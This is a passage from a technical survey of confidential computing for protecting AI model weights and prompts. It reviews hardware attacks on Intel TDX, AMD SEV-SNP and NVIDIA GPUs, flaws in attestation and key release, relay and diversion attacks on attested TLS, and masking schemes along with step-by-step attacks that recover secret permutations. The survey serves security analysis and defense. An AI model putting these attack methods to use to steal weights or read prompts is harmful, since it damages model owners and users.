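Debug mode lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's memory in plaintext, and TDX normally forbids it in production. The setting is stored in memory encrypted under a key the attacker doesn't have, so the attacker can only overwrite it with data that decrypts to noise. Each overwrite has a 50% chance of turning the debug bit on, so five tries succeed with a probability of about 97%. The attacker then copies the memory in plaintext and restores the original ciphertext, so the victim doesn't detect the change. If the victim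 has loaded the reference file, the copy contains whatever part of the weights is in main memory, and possibly the data key.

The stronger mode blocks this because the authentication codes depend on the key, so data written under one machine's key fails the check under another's. An attacker who tampers only with their own machine can still replace the record of what software it started with, and so obtain a genuine signature on a false statement.

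The demonstrated effect on AMD is weaker. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that the device can interfere with a protected virtual machine, which may then keep using old contents, but they report the forged attestation and the switch to debug mode only for Intel. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system rather than only read data from it.

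### Corrupting AMD's page table from software

Several recent attacks on SEV-SNP target the processor's interconnect and need no probe on the memory. AMD builds its server processors from several small chips joined by this interconnect, the Infinity Fabric, which carries every memory request. It has to be configured each time the machine starts, because the right settings depend on the motherboard and the attached devices. AMD leaves much of this to the UEFI, which its own threat model treats as untrusted, and uses the security co-processor to check the result. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from the ETH Zurich research group that found the flaws, attributes them to a gap between what makes an interconnect fast and what makes it secure.

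Fabricked, which Schlüter and colleagues disclosed in April 2026, corrupts the reverse map table before any customer uses the machine. The security co-processor fills in this table at startup, but a malicious UEFI reroutes the writes to a device instead of to memory. The co-processor reports success even though the table, which should protect every page, is still blank. The hypervisor can then set the table's entries freely. This let the researchers read and write a customer's memory and forge attestation reports.

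Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* (2026) reports that the attack succeeds 100% of the time. AMD has released fixes for its Zen 3 to Zen 5 server processors. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes a related attack that makes the co-processor write values the attacker chose.

Staleus uses stale data, as DDRop does, but produces it through software. Processor cores keep recently used data in caches, so main memory may not yet hold the newest value. Normally the hardware checks the caches before it answers a memory request. Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *STALEUS*, found that the hypervisor can change a setting to make the security co-processor skip this check. The co-processor then reads old values, and when it writes a new value, the hypervisor can overwrite it with an older one from a cache.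 Schlüter and Shinde attacked the page that holds a virtual machine's debug setting and the data for its attestation report.

Schlüter and Shinde (*Staleus*, 2026) turned on debug mode in a machine that had already passed attestation. They also biased the random number generator of the Linux system inside it, which matters for everything that depends on unpredictable numbers, including the secrets in a TLS handshake. The attack works on Zen 4 and Zen 5 and succeeded every time. On their web page, they say that AMD accepted the flaw as within its threat model and issued an advisory, but they do not mention a patch.

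Mior followed in November. It resembles Fabricked but adds a graphics card that the researchers controlled. They believe that the co-processor reads its values back to check them, so they redirected the traffic to the card, which could return the expected values. *Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, although it needs such a device, and any server that runs a large model already has several.

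The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the debug attack worked in all 1,000 attempts. The researchers tested only one processor, a Zen 5 model. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected, but had no suitable machine to test this.

### Diverting a program and reading leftovers

StackWarp, which the CISPA research centre in Germany disclosed in January 2026, does not involve the page table. A running program keeps its temporary values, and the places to return to after each subroutine, in a region of memory called the stack. The stack pointer marks the current position. Zhang and colleagues found an undocumented control bit that lets a hypervisor shift this pointer inside a protected virtual machine, provided the attacker's own code runs on the same processor core at the same time. The program then reads the wrong value or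 continues in the wrong place, without the attacker having to decrypt anything.

CISPA's press release *StackWarp* (Theobald, 2026) reports that researchers logged in without the right password, gained administrator rights, and ran their own code in the kernel, the core of the virtual machine's operating system. An attacker with that access could read the weights as easily as the owner can.

They also used an old method to recover an RSA private key from one faulty signature. Programs usually compute an RSA signature separately for each of the two secret primes and combine the halves. If a fault corrupts one half, the signature is correct for one prime and wrong for the other. Raising the faulty signature to the public exponent and subtracting the message gives a number divisible by only one of the primes, so the greatest common divisor of that number and the public modulus is that prime.

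Skyfall, which researchers at ETH Zurich and Google disclosed in the same week as Mior, attacks confidentiality. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in its cache the data lies. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with somebody else's data before it detects the mistake, and traces of that data show up in timing. *SKYFALL* extends this known weakness to addresses that earlier attacks could not reach.

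The hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start, and part of the virtual machine's saved state stays in the cache. The team recovered register contents, including a disk-encryption key. They altered the test machine to pause while the key was in a register, but The Hacker News reports that a real attacker could get the same effect by stepping through the victim's program.

AMD's response varies from one attack to the next:

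| Attack | Made public | What the attacker gains | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackWarp | January 2026 | control over the customer's programs | microcode from July and October 2025 |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | reading and writing memory, forged reports | firmware for Zen 3 to Zen 5 |
| Staleus | August 2026 | reading and writing memory | advisory issued, no patch reported |
| Mior | November 2026 | reading and writing memory, forged reports | co-processor firmware dated 12 August, platform firmware planned for December |
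| Skyfall | November 2026 | register contents, a disk key | microcode dated 12 August, platform firmware planned for November |

The dates for StackWarp come from The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), which adds that patches for some embedded processors were scheduled for April 2026. For virtual machines that need especially strong integrity, CISPA also advises operators to turn off hyperthreading, which lets two programs share a core.

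Patching is awkward here because the cloud company, which is the adversary, installs the updates. A customer can require recent firmware by checking the version in the attestation report, but this check works only while nobody can forge the report. Mior, which is unrelated to the flaw behind Fabricked and to its fix, arrived seven months later. A customer who had insisted on every available update would still have been exposed to flaws known only to the research group and AMD.

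### Tracing memory accesses on Intel

Memory encryption hides the data a program reads but not the addresses it reads from. AMD's notice *TDXRay* (May 2026) describes a tool of the same name that lets a host track the memory accesses of an Intel TDX virtual machine. The tool combines four techniques and can track accesses by 4 KB page or by 64-byte cache line.

For a language model, the program that cuts a prompt into tokens is an obvious place to look. It usually runs on the main processor and searches a large table for each fragment of the text, so the sequence of addresses depends on the words. An operator who can follow single lines could try to work backwards from the addresses to the prompt. Multiplying matrices gives away much less, because in a simple model the GPU reads the same weights in the same order whatever the prompt. (Many recent models, Kimi K2 among them, activate only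 some of their parts for each token, and for those the choice depends on the text.)

A patch would be hard to design because the host needs some control over memory to manage the machine. AMD reviewed the work for its own products, found no new vulnerability in them, and considers such side channels outside the SEV-SNP threat model. It advises programmers to write constant-time code, which cryptographers do for routines of a few hundred lines. To protect prompts, developers would have to do the same for the software that handles them, where the entire text is secret.

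### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Access control on a GPU depends on the memory keeping what the GPU wrote, which Rowhammer attacks can prevent. Memory cells store bits as small electric charges, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain charge from the neighbouring rows until some bits flip. An attacker can therefore corrupt a victim's data without accessing it directly. To prevent this, memory chips detect rows that a program uses unusually often and refresh the rows next to them.

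In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues at the University of Toronto disclosed GPUThor, which varies its access pattern to evade this defence. They tested four NVIDIA workstation cards, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). They flipped 72,000 to 377,000 bits per gigabyte with error correction switched off. They then took full control of the host computer from a GPU program without special rights.

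NVIDIA had recommended error correction against earlier attacks of this kind. These codes typically correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three flips can look like a different single error, which the hardware then "corrects" to a wrong value. With error correction on, GPUThor produced far fewer errors, including two such triple flips. It also forced the A6000 to reset about every two hours, which kills every program running on the card. The team told NVIDIA in April, and there was no patch when TechRadar reported the attack.

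Flipped bits can ruin a model. Each weight in the reference file takes one byte. In a common 8-bit format, flipping the most significant exponent bit of a small weight multiplies the weight by 256, which turns 0.02 into 5.

All four cards use GDDR6 memory. They don't include any of NVIDIA's data-centre cards with stacked memory in the package, so nobody has shown that GPUThor works on an A100, an H100 or a B200. This does not show that those cards are safe. Rowhammer attacks on GPUs have advanced quickly. Broadly the same group produced three in eighteen months, and enabling error correction stopped each of the first two.

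### The dispute over physical access

Intel and AMD treat the interposer attacks as outside what they promised. After TEE.fail, AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel also kept to its earlier position. Intel had said in a notice on two older interposer attacks that AES-XTS gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data if the attacker has physical access, and noted that it had published this in 2021. For attacks that redirect addresses, Intel recommends in the notice using cryptographic integrity, which newer Xeon processors support.

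The vendors are right about their documents, since neither TEE.fail nor DDRop contradicts a published guarantee. A company that read the 2021 publication carefully would not have been surprised by either attack. NVIDIA's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

The researchers answer that customers buy these products to protect themselves from the operator, who owns the building where the machines run. Chuang and colleagues contrast the vendors' threat model, in which a data centre provides physical security, with the way people actually use TEEs. Some of the systems they attacked let anyone join with a machine at home, as long as it presents a valid attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues argue that ordinary clouds are exposed too, because DDRop needs brief physical access only once and then runs in software. They mention that such access could come through technicians who work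 on the racks, tampering during delivery, or authorities who compel the provider to cooperate.

The researchers have the stronger case wherever the customer doesn't trust the operator. The vendors' threat model covers an administrator working remotely but not the same administrator physically tampering with the server, although the customer has the same reason to fear both. The parts for DDRop are cheap enough that their price won't deter anyone with physical access to the server.

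The exclusion matters much less for a developer that keeps its weights in its own guarded building. The most likely attacker there is a remote intruder with a stolen password, who can't install an interposer and for whom a patched TEE is a serious obstacle. However, RAND's two highest security levels call for protection against physical attack, which none of these server processors provides on its own.

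Chuang and colleagues report that operators of some decentralised systems have begun to check where a processor is. One approach accepts only machines that a known cloud company vouches for, and a stricter one accepts only individual processors on an approved list. Intel suggests a similar check, in which platform owners can show during attestation which machines they control. These checks exclude hobbyists who attach an interposer to a machine at home, but they require customers to trust the data centre's staff again, which many had hoped to avoid.

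## Attestation and the release of decryption keys for weights

The owner of the reference weight file wants evidence that a rented server is a genuine protected machine running approved software before sending it the file's 32-byte data key. The processor provides this evidence in an attestation report, which it signs with its attestation key. The report contains a measurement (a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with) and 64 bytes of "report data" that the virtual machine fills in itself. A certificate from the chip maker ties the attestation key to one chip.

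### One key release, step by step

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a procedure for releasing a weight key in June 2025. In September 2026 the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published a similar one as a proposed open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), according to Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*. For the reference file, a release would go roughly like this:

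1. The encrypted terabyte arrives on the server's disk with its wrapped data key. A confidential virtual machine starts a loader program.
2. The loader generates a fresh pair of transport keys, one public and one private, and asks the key broker for a challenge. The broker replies with a random number that it will accept only once.
3. The loader puts a hash of the challenge and its public transport key into the report data, and the processor signs the report. If the owner's policy requires it, the GPU signs a report of its own over the same challenge.
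4. The broker follows the certificates from each attestation key up to the chip maker's root key. It verifies the signatures, checks that nobody has revoked the certificates, and checks that the challenge is the one it just issued. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved ones.
5. If everything matches, the broker unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the loader's public transport key. Otherwise it sends nothing.
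6. The loader recovers the data key with its private transport key and decrypts the file.

The challenge stops an attacker from replaying a report that the machine signed before somebody changed its software. If an attacker instead forwards the challenge to an honest machine and passes its report back to the broker, the transport key ensures that only the honest machine can decrypt the data key that the broker returns.

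The loader need not be secret, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against putting secrets in it, since anyone can reverse-engineer the program. A general loader can serve many models, so its measurement seldom changes.

In WCM, a manifest identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements. The model's builder and the custodian who runs the broker both sign it. The broker must be configured in advance to trust a specific manifest, because otherwise a thief could write one that approves everything and sign it with their own keys.

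OPAQUE's public demonstration runs the broker and the loader as one ordinary Python program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes a run in which the program released the key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The program also passed all 91 tests in the accompanying suite, but these skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The demonstration therefore confirms that the software applies its policy correctly, which is the easy part, but does not test the hardware. By its own account, OPAQUE has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

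WCM also makes permission temporary. The loader must renew it at set intervals, and if renewal fails, it must stop serving the model and erase the key. The loader has to do this itself because the broker cannot do it remotely, and it needs a clock that the operator cannot set back. It must also clear the decrypted weights from the GPUs, since erasing the key achieves little while they remain there.

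### Checking the server before sending a prompt

A customer can also use attestation to hide prompts from the provider. In an ordinary service, TLS ends at the provider's front-end server, which decrypts the prompt and passes it on, so the provider can read the prompt even if the model runs in a TEE behind that server. To prevent this, the client fetches an attestation report, checks it as the broker does in step 4, and encrypts the prompt with the public key in the report so that only the TEE can read it. If the check fails, the client does not send the prompt.

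Few customers can judge whether a hash belongs to harmless software, so they depend on somebody who can. The main deployed services differ in how much they let outsiders inspect:

- Apple's Private Cloud Compute runs on Apple's own chips. According to the blog Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build in a transparency log, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log.
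- Alibaba's Confidential MaaS runs models in confidential virtual machines. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, explain that a gateway ends the outer TLS connection, but an inner layer of encryption continues into the virtual machine. Alibaba publishes the client software, so outsiders can examine how it sets up that inner layer.
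- Meta's Private Processing handles AI requests from WhatsApp users. Outside researchers have analysed its attestation protocol and reported flaws in it.

Apple's log gives outsiders the most to inspect. A user's device refuses to connect to software that isn't in the log, so Apple could not run a spying version for a single user without publishing it where researchers could find it. Someone still has to examine the published software, because the log does not show that it is harmless. The user also relies on the device to perform the check, and Apple writes the device's software.

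### What one stolen attestation key permits

The broker verifies a signature using only the message, the signature and the public key, so verification gives the same result whether a processor made the signature or a thief made it on a laptop with a copy of the private key. Pogorelec notes this limit in WCM, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved it.

Suppose a thief has a copy of the encrypted reference file and an attestation key taken from an Intel server with an interposer, which Chuang and colleagues showed is possible. The thief asks the broker for a challenge, writes a report that contains the approved measurement and the thief's own transport key, and signs it. The report is fresh because the thief has just signed it, and its certificates are valid, so the broker sends the data key. The thief then decrypts the file on an unprotected computer.

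Requiring an attestation report from the GPU may not stop a thief, who can install a genuine GPU of the approved type and have it sign the challenge. The data key still goes to a program that the thief controls on the main processor.

A thief can use the key far from the machine it came from. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, warn that one compromised TEE anywhere in the world could break the security of all connections that rely on this kind of evidence. The chip maker can revoke the key, but only after learning of the theft, and an operator who took it from their own server has no reason to report it. Revocation reduces the number of prompts exposed, because later customers will refuse the connection, but it cannot protect a model that the thief has already decrypted.

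However, the thief cannot choose which chip to impersonate, because the chip maker's certificate still ties a stolen key to its original chip (Sakurai 2026, *TEE Anchor*). A broker that accepts only chips on a list, rather than any genuine chip, would reject the forged report unless the key came from a listed chip.

Attackers can sometimes get a false attestation report without stealing a key. According to Tom's Hardware and The Hacker News, the Fabricked and Mior attacks do this on AMD servers.

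### Diversion to another machine

Attested TLS adds attestation to the TLS handshake so that a client can check a server's software while connecting. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura examined two versions, Intel's RA-TLS and a draft internet standard, that send attestation evidence in place of the server's usual certificate. In both, the client learns which software the server runs but no longer checks that the server belongs to a particular domain, such as api.example.com.

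An attacker who controls the network can exploit this in a diversion attack:

1. Client → api.example.com: a connection request with a fresh random number. The attacker reroutes it to machine B.
2. Machine B → client: a key share, and evidence that B is running the approved software.
3. The client verifies the signature, the measurement and the random number, and all three are correct.
4. Client → machine B: the prompt, encrypted with the key that the client now shares with B.

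If B's protection is intact and it runs the approved program, its owner cannot read the prompt, though the prompt may have gone to another company or country. The diversion is more serious if the attacker has broken B's protection. The IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) therefore defines the diversion attacker as someone who controls the network and has the attestation key of any machine in the world. With that key, the attacker can have B run a program that records every prompt and still send evidence for the approved program.

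Attestation shows what software a machine runs, but not whose machine it is. Checking an ordinary certificate along with the attestation evidence mostly solves this problem, because an attacker would also need the private key for api.example.com.

### Relaying another server's evidence

In a relay attack, the evidence comes from the right server and is entirely genuine, but the client's connection ends somewhere else:

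1. Client → attacker: a connection request with a fresh random number.
2. Attacker → genuine server: a separate request containing the client's random number.
3. Genuine server → attacker: evidence that covers this number.
4. Attacker → client: the same evidence, with the attacker's own key share.
5. Client → attacker: the prompt, encrypted with a key that the attacker knows.
6. Attacker → genuine server: the prompt again, over the attacker's own connection. The attacker passes the answer back, so the client sees nothing wrong.

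If the evidence covers only the client's random number, the attacker needs no secret from the genuine server. Better designs also put the server's public key into the report data, so the attacker needs the matching private key to sign the handshake in step 4. The attacker could get that key through a software bug or from whoever installed it on the server. The processor cannot prevent this, because it signs whatever report data the virtual machine supplies and does not check who else holds the private key.

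| | Diversion | Relay |
|---|---|---|
| Machine that the evidence describes | the one that receives the prompt | a genuine server elsewhere |
| What the attacker needs to read the prompt | the network and one broken machine or stolen attestation key | the network and, in better designs, the server's private TLS key |
| What the client fails to check | whose machine it is | whether the evidence belongs to this connection |

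Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, tested seven ways of binding evidence to a connection during the handshake, and all seven failed. The methods used random numbers, the server's public key, a value derived from the client's opening message, and combinations of these.

In TLS, the keys that protect prompts depend on all the handshake messages up to the server's Finished message. The server sends its attestation evidence before that message, so these keys do not yet exist when the processor signs the evidence. The signature can cover at most the earlier key that encrypts the rest of the handshake. That is not enough, because the client has not yet authenticated the server when the two sides derive this key.

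### Assumptions and affected systems

Sardar and his co-authors checked the protocols with ProVerif, which assumes perfect cryptography, so the relay attacks work even with strong hash functions and sound Diffie-Hellman groups. They started from a version of the protocol in which they had already fixed diversion, to show that relay attacks would remain. They modelled a full Diffie-Hellman handshake in which only the server authenticates itself, and did not cover connections that resume from an earlier key.

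The most debatable assumption in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) is that an attacker might obtain the server's private TLS key while the TEE stays intact. The paper defends this assumption by listing ways it could happen, including weak random numbers. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a flaw in which an instruction for generating random numbers could return insufficiently random values and still report success. A program that relied on that instruction could generate a guessable key. The paper does not claim that this has happened in any attested TLS system.

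The public vulnerability record names fewer affected systems than the research. VulDB's *CVE-2026-33697 in cocos* lists only versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 of Cocos AI, a platform for confidential computing, on both AMD and Intel processors. But Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* accepts the finding and lists three other affected systems: Meta's Private Processing, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and a proof of concept from an industry consortium. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10 and classes the attack as highly complex and requiring local access.

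The consortium archived its version in July. Privasys, another affected company, published several advisories and switched to a different design in early September. In their September draft, Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable. In July they had listed Meta's system as covering only the client's random number, but in September they listed its updated specification as covering both a random number and the server's public key. On 27 September, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed only older versions of Contrast, which suggests that version 1.16.0 contains a fix.

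Sardar and colleagues compare the severity score of their protocol flaw, 7.5, with 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores are poor evidence for this. TEE.fail let researchers extract an Intel attestation key, but it has no score because the vendors exclude physical attacks. A better argument for the conclusion is that the first fixes were incomplete and reviewers kept finding errors. In August, Cocos AI reported that its software could accept evidence with empty report data from AMD machines, so the evidence was not bound to anything. That ordinary programming mistake received a severity score of 9.1, higher than the protocol flaw.

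Press coverage has often treated the two attacks as one, although they need different fixes. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, for example, introduces the problem as diversion and then describes the seven failed defences against relay.

### Attesting after the handshake

Sardar and colleagues recommend post-handshake attestation, in which the client and server complete a normal TLS handshake before the server sends its evidence. The evidence covers a value derived from the secrets of that session. A relay attacker has one session with the client and another with the server, each with different secrets, so evidence made for one fails verification in the other.

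Attesting after the handshake adds some delay, because the client must hold back its prompt until the evidence arrives. The client should repeat the check periodically on long connections anyway, so Sardar and colleagues argue that sending evidence during the handshake only adds complexity. Their slides list attacks on designs that attest before or during the handshake and none on those that attest afterwards, but that does not prove that attesting afterwards is secure.

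Post-handshake attestation alone does not stop diversion. A diverted client shares a session with machine B, so B can produce evidence that matches that session. The client still needs a certificate or other proof of whose machine it has reached.

TLSLatch, built by Gu, Chen and colleagues, binds the attestation evidence to the server's key share for the current connection. The evidence shows that the protected virtual machine generated the share, and a client-side program blocks outgoing data until it has verified this. A thief with the server's long-term certificate key can sign a new key share but cannot get evidence that the virtual machine generated it. The thief can still succeed with access to another machine that the client would accept.

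TLSLatch works with existing applications and TLS libraries and is faster than methods that encrypt the data twice. On a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, 64 MB requests took 44% to 82% less time than with Alibaba's method. The time saved matters more for large uploaded documents than for short prompts.

### Endorsement by the machine's owner

Sakurai proposed TEE Anchor to establish who owns a machine. For each processor it owns, an organisation reads the identifier and signs a certificate. When a client or broker later checks an attestation report, it also checks that the processor has such a certificate. In Sakurai's tests, this check added about 5 milliseconds.

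A thief using a key taken from a server at home would then fail the check, because the organisation never endorsed that server's chip. The organisation can also withdraw a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip maker if it sells the machine or suspects tampering.

Similar schemes have narrower reach. AMD can issue special attestation keys to registered cloud companies, and Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let owners vouch for Intel machines. Proof of Cloud keeps a shared register of chips and their locations, but adding a machine requires costly checks and a majority vote of its members. TEE Anchor covers Intel, AMD and Arm, although Sakurai had to test the Arm version on an emulator because no production hardware was available.

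Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also mitigates relay attacks, assuming that only a physical attack can extract the server's private TLS key and that a machine in a guarded building is therefore safe. That assumption leaves out software bugs and weak random numbers, which Sardar and colleagues explicitly include. Those risks are a reason to use session binding and owner endorsement together.

Endorsement, like other checks on a processor's location, still requires the customer to trust the data centre's staff. An independent endorser might help. *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the certificate authority DigiCert has begun to vouch for systems in Google's cloud. An outside company can confirm that a server belongs to Google, but it cannot monitor everyone who opens the server's case.

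### The vendors' defence

Van Lare, an engineer at the confidential-computing company Anjuna, gives the vendors' case in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (2026). He says the researchers broke one way of attaching evidence to a connection, but did not break the hardware or attestation itself. He recommends attesting each machine first and giving a shared secret only to those that pass. Those machines then use the secret to authenticate their connections. An attacker who only relays evidence never receives the secret.

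Van Lare, whose company sells the approach he recommends, is right that the relay attack is a protocol failure, and his remedy resembles the weight-key release described above. But his claim that the secret would exist only inside attested machines fails once somebody has extracted an attestation key, because that person can forge evidence, receive the secret and join as a trusted machine. An attacker who obtains a loader's private transport key could also relay the loader's evidence and decrypt whatever the broker sends.

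Kolga and Albers (2026) share the researchers' concern about the server's private key in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*. They propose protecting the key with SVSM, a small privileged layer inside the virtual machine that runs separately from its main operating system. Kolga works on confidential computing at Google Cloud.

### The remaining trusted parties

Even if the protocol is sound and nobody has stolen a key, the owner of the weights still has to trust the chip maker. According to Sakurai, the chip maker knows either the attestation keys or the secrets from which they derive. It could therefore forge a report, as could an intruder in its systems or a government that compelled it to help. Some clouds add a virtual security chip that records how the machine started. In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) asks who holds the secret behind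 that chip on Microsoft's Azure, because whoever does could fake its records.

The broker can release the data key to anyone, so its location matters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three options. A key service from the same cloud company is the most convenient, but a thief who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the service's policy and decrypt the weights. A broker on the owner's own machine avoids this, but the owner must then secure the keys and write the code that checks attestation reports, where mistakes like Cocos AI's are easy to make. A broker inside the TEE keeps the key there permanently, as RAND's two highest security levels require, but some current TEEs have no permanent storage, so the broker may have to run without interruption to avoid losing its keys.

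Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the broker offline except while a model is loading. A model may load in a few minutes and then run for months, so this would remove most opportunities to attack the broker. However, WCM's renewals need a broker that is regularly available, so an owner has to choose between a broker that is harder to reach and permission that expires quickly.

Both the owner and the customer rely on whoever wrote the inference code. A measurement identifies a program, but a program that can export the weights will still pass attestation if someone has approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read the source code. They also recommend reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. The customer can then compile the published code and compare the result with the version on the server.

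Reproducible builds let reviewers check that a program matches its source, but they do not reveal flaws that every reviewer missed in the source itself. The risk of such flaws grows with the amount of code, and an image for running a model normally includes a language interpreter and many outside libraries. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the loader needs.

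## Computing on weights and prompts without revealing them

Once the key broker has released the data key, a processor holds the weights and the prompt in plaintext, and an attacker who breaks into that processor gets both. Several techniques try to avoid this by having a machine compute on numbers it cannot decode. Most of a language model's running time goes to multiplying vectors by large matrices of weights, which is one of the easier operations to delegate to an untrusted machine.

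### Masking a vector

Suppose a small TEE holds a vector *x* derived from a prompt, and a fast GPU that the customer doesn't trust holds a weight matrix *W*. Let *x* = (4, 7), and let *W* have the rows (2, 1) and (3, 5). With all arithmetic modulo 101, the two can share the work like this:

1. The TEE picks a random mask *m* = (60, 95) and sends the GPU *x* + *m* = (64, 1).
2. The GPU multiplies by *W* and returns (28, 96).
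3. The TEE subtracts *Wm* = (13, 49), which leaves (15, 47). This is *Wx*.

The GPU receives only (64, 1), and the mask is a one-time pad, so the GPU's owner learns nothing about the prompt. The mask does not hide *W*, which the GPU holds in plaintext.

Tramèr and Boneh published this method in 2019 under the name Slalom. A true one-time pad needs whole numbers in a fixed range, so Slalom rounds the model's fractions, which loses some accuracy. Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues (2026), in *SpliTEE*, add random noise to the original fractions instead. The noise can't be too large, because a computer stores a limited number of digits, and a very large mask would leave no room for those of *x*. SpliTEE therefore guarantees differential privacy, which limits how much the masked vector can reveal about *x* but is weaker than perfect secrecy.

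The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B on a server with Intel TDX. Splitting the work was nearly twice as fast as running the whole model on the protected CPU. When the vectors were left unmasked, an attacker's model reconstructed prompts with almost 80% accuracy. When noise masked them, it did not do significantly better than guessing words that are common in any prompt.

A GPU with its own TEE, such as the H100, makes the split unnecessary with little loss of speed. Masking is useful mainly on machines whose GPU lacks one, including phones and home computers.

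### Why a fixed set of masks fails

Step 3 uses *Wm*, which takes as much work to compute as *Wx*, the product the protocol is meant to avoid computing in the TEE. The TEE can prepare masks and their products in advance, but each mask can be used for only one vector, so a model needs new masks in every layer for every token.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) shows how saving work at this step can make a system vulnerable. Its main target was a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which tries to protect weights on a device that the adversary owns. Masking a vector doesn't hide a matrix, so the system shuffles the matrix with a permutation kept secret inside the TEE. In the example above, swapping the columns of *W* gives the rows (1, 2) and (5, 3). Multiplying this by the vector shuffled the same way, (7, 4),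 still gives (15, 47). The GPU already has the vector in its original order, so the adversary could find the permutation by comparing it with the shuffled vector. To prevent this, the TEE also adds a mask.

With fresh masks, LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token after a 128-token prompt. The faster version stores ten masks per layer with their products. For each new vector, it combines the masks using random coefficients and combines the stored products using the same coefficients. This reduced the wait to 3.61 seconds.

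The new masks look random, but all of them are combinations of the same ten vectors. Here is the attack in miniature, with one stored mask and vectors of three entries:

1. The attacker controls everything outside the TEE and submits (0, 0, 0). The TEE returns the mask alone, say (5, 10, 15), so every mask must be a multiple of (1, 2, 3).
2. The attacker submits (1, 0, 0) and gets back (4, 9, 12).
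3. Subtracting 4 × (1, 2, 3) leaves (0, 1, 0). No other multiple leaves a single 1, so the permutation moves the first entry to second place.

On LLaMA-3 8B, the vectors have 14,336 entries and the attack needs 14,346 queries. It recovered a layer's secret permutation in about 6.2 minutes on a single processor thread. For a model with 405 billion parameters, it took about 101 minutes per layer. The reconstructed 8B model and the original both scored 82.34% on a set of mathematics problems. The reconstructed model ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18 because it no longer used the TEE.

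Storing more masks only lengthens the attack proportionally, and using a random subset each time does not stop it. This is one-time pad reuse again, though it is harder to spot because no two masks are equal. Saini and colleagues attacked their own simulation rather than a commercial product, but they assumed a flawless TEE.

The same weakness affects a method of catching dishonest GPUs. In a system called Soter, the TEE mixes test vectors, whose answers it already knows, with the real ones. It builds the tests from ten fixed vectors, so an attacker can learn to recognise the tests, answer them correctly and falsify the other results.

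*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes Talaria, a system designed to hide prompts from the provider and weights from the customer. The parts of the model that need no weights run in a confidential virtual machine that the customer controls, and the provider's GPU multiplies masked vectors by the weights, *W*. To remove a mask *m* from the result, the customer's machine needs *Wm*, which it can't compute because it must not have *W*. The provider therefore multiplies a set of base vectors by *W* once. Each mask is a secret combination of those vectors, so the customer's machine can get *Wm* by combining the products in the same way. In tests, the share of tokens an attacker could reconstruct fell from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%.

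However, the provider knows the base vectors, and there are fewer of them than a vector has entries. The algebra that cancels the masks in Saini and colleagues' attack would also cancel these masks, and expose the part of each prompt vector outside the span of the base vectors. Huang and colleagues' secrecy argument assumes masks that look random in every direction, which is impossible for masks built from so few base vectors. Adding base vectors would shrink the exposed part, but each one gives the customer's machine another equation about *W*. That machine also has unmasked vectors and their true products, and enough such pairs determine *W*. The weights therefore stay secret only if the attested software stops the customer from collecting these pairs.

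### Disguising weights on a user's device

A completely random mask on the weights themselves would hide them well, but removing its effect would again cost as much as the original multiplication. Designers have therefore settled for cheaper disguises. In September, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, examined seven published schemes and found that all of them use one or more of four operations. They change a small number of entries (*S*), add a matrix with a very simple structure (*L*), rescale the columns (*D*) or shuffle them (Π). Any combination of these can be written as

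disguised weights = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π.
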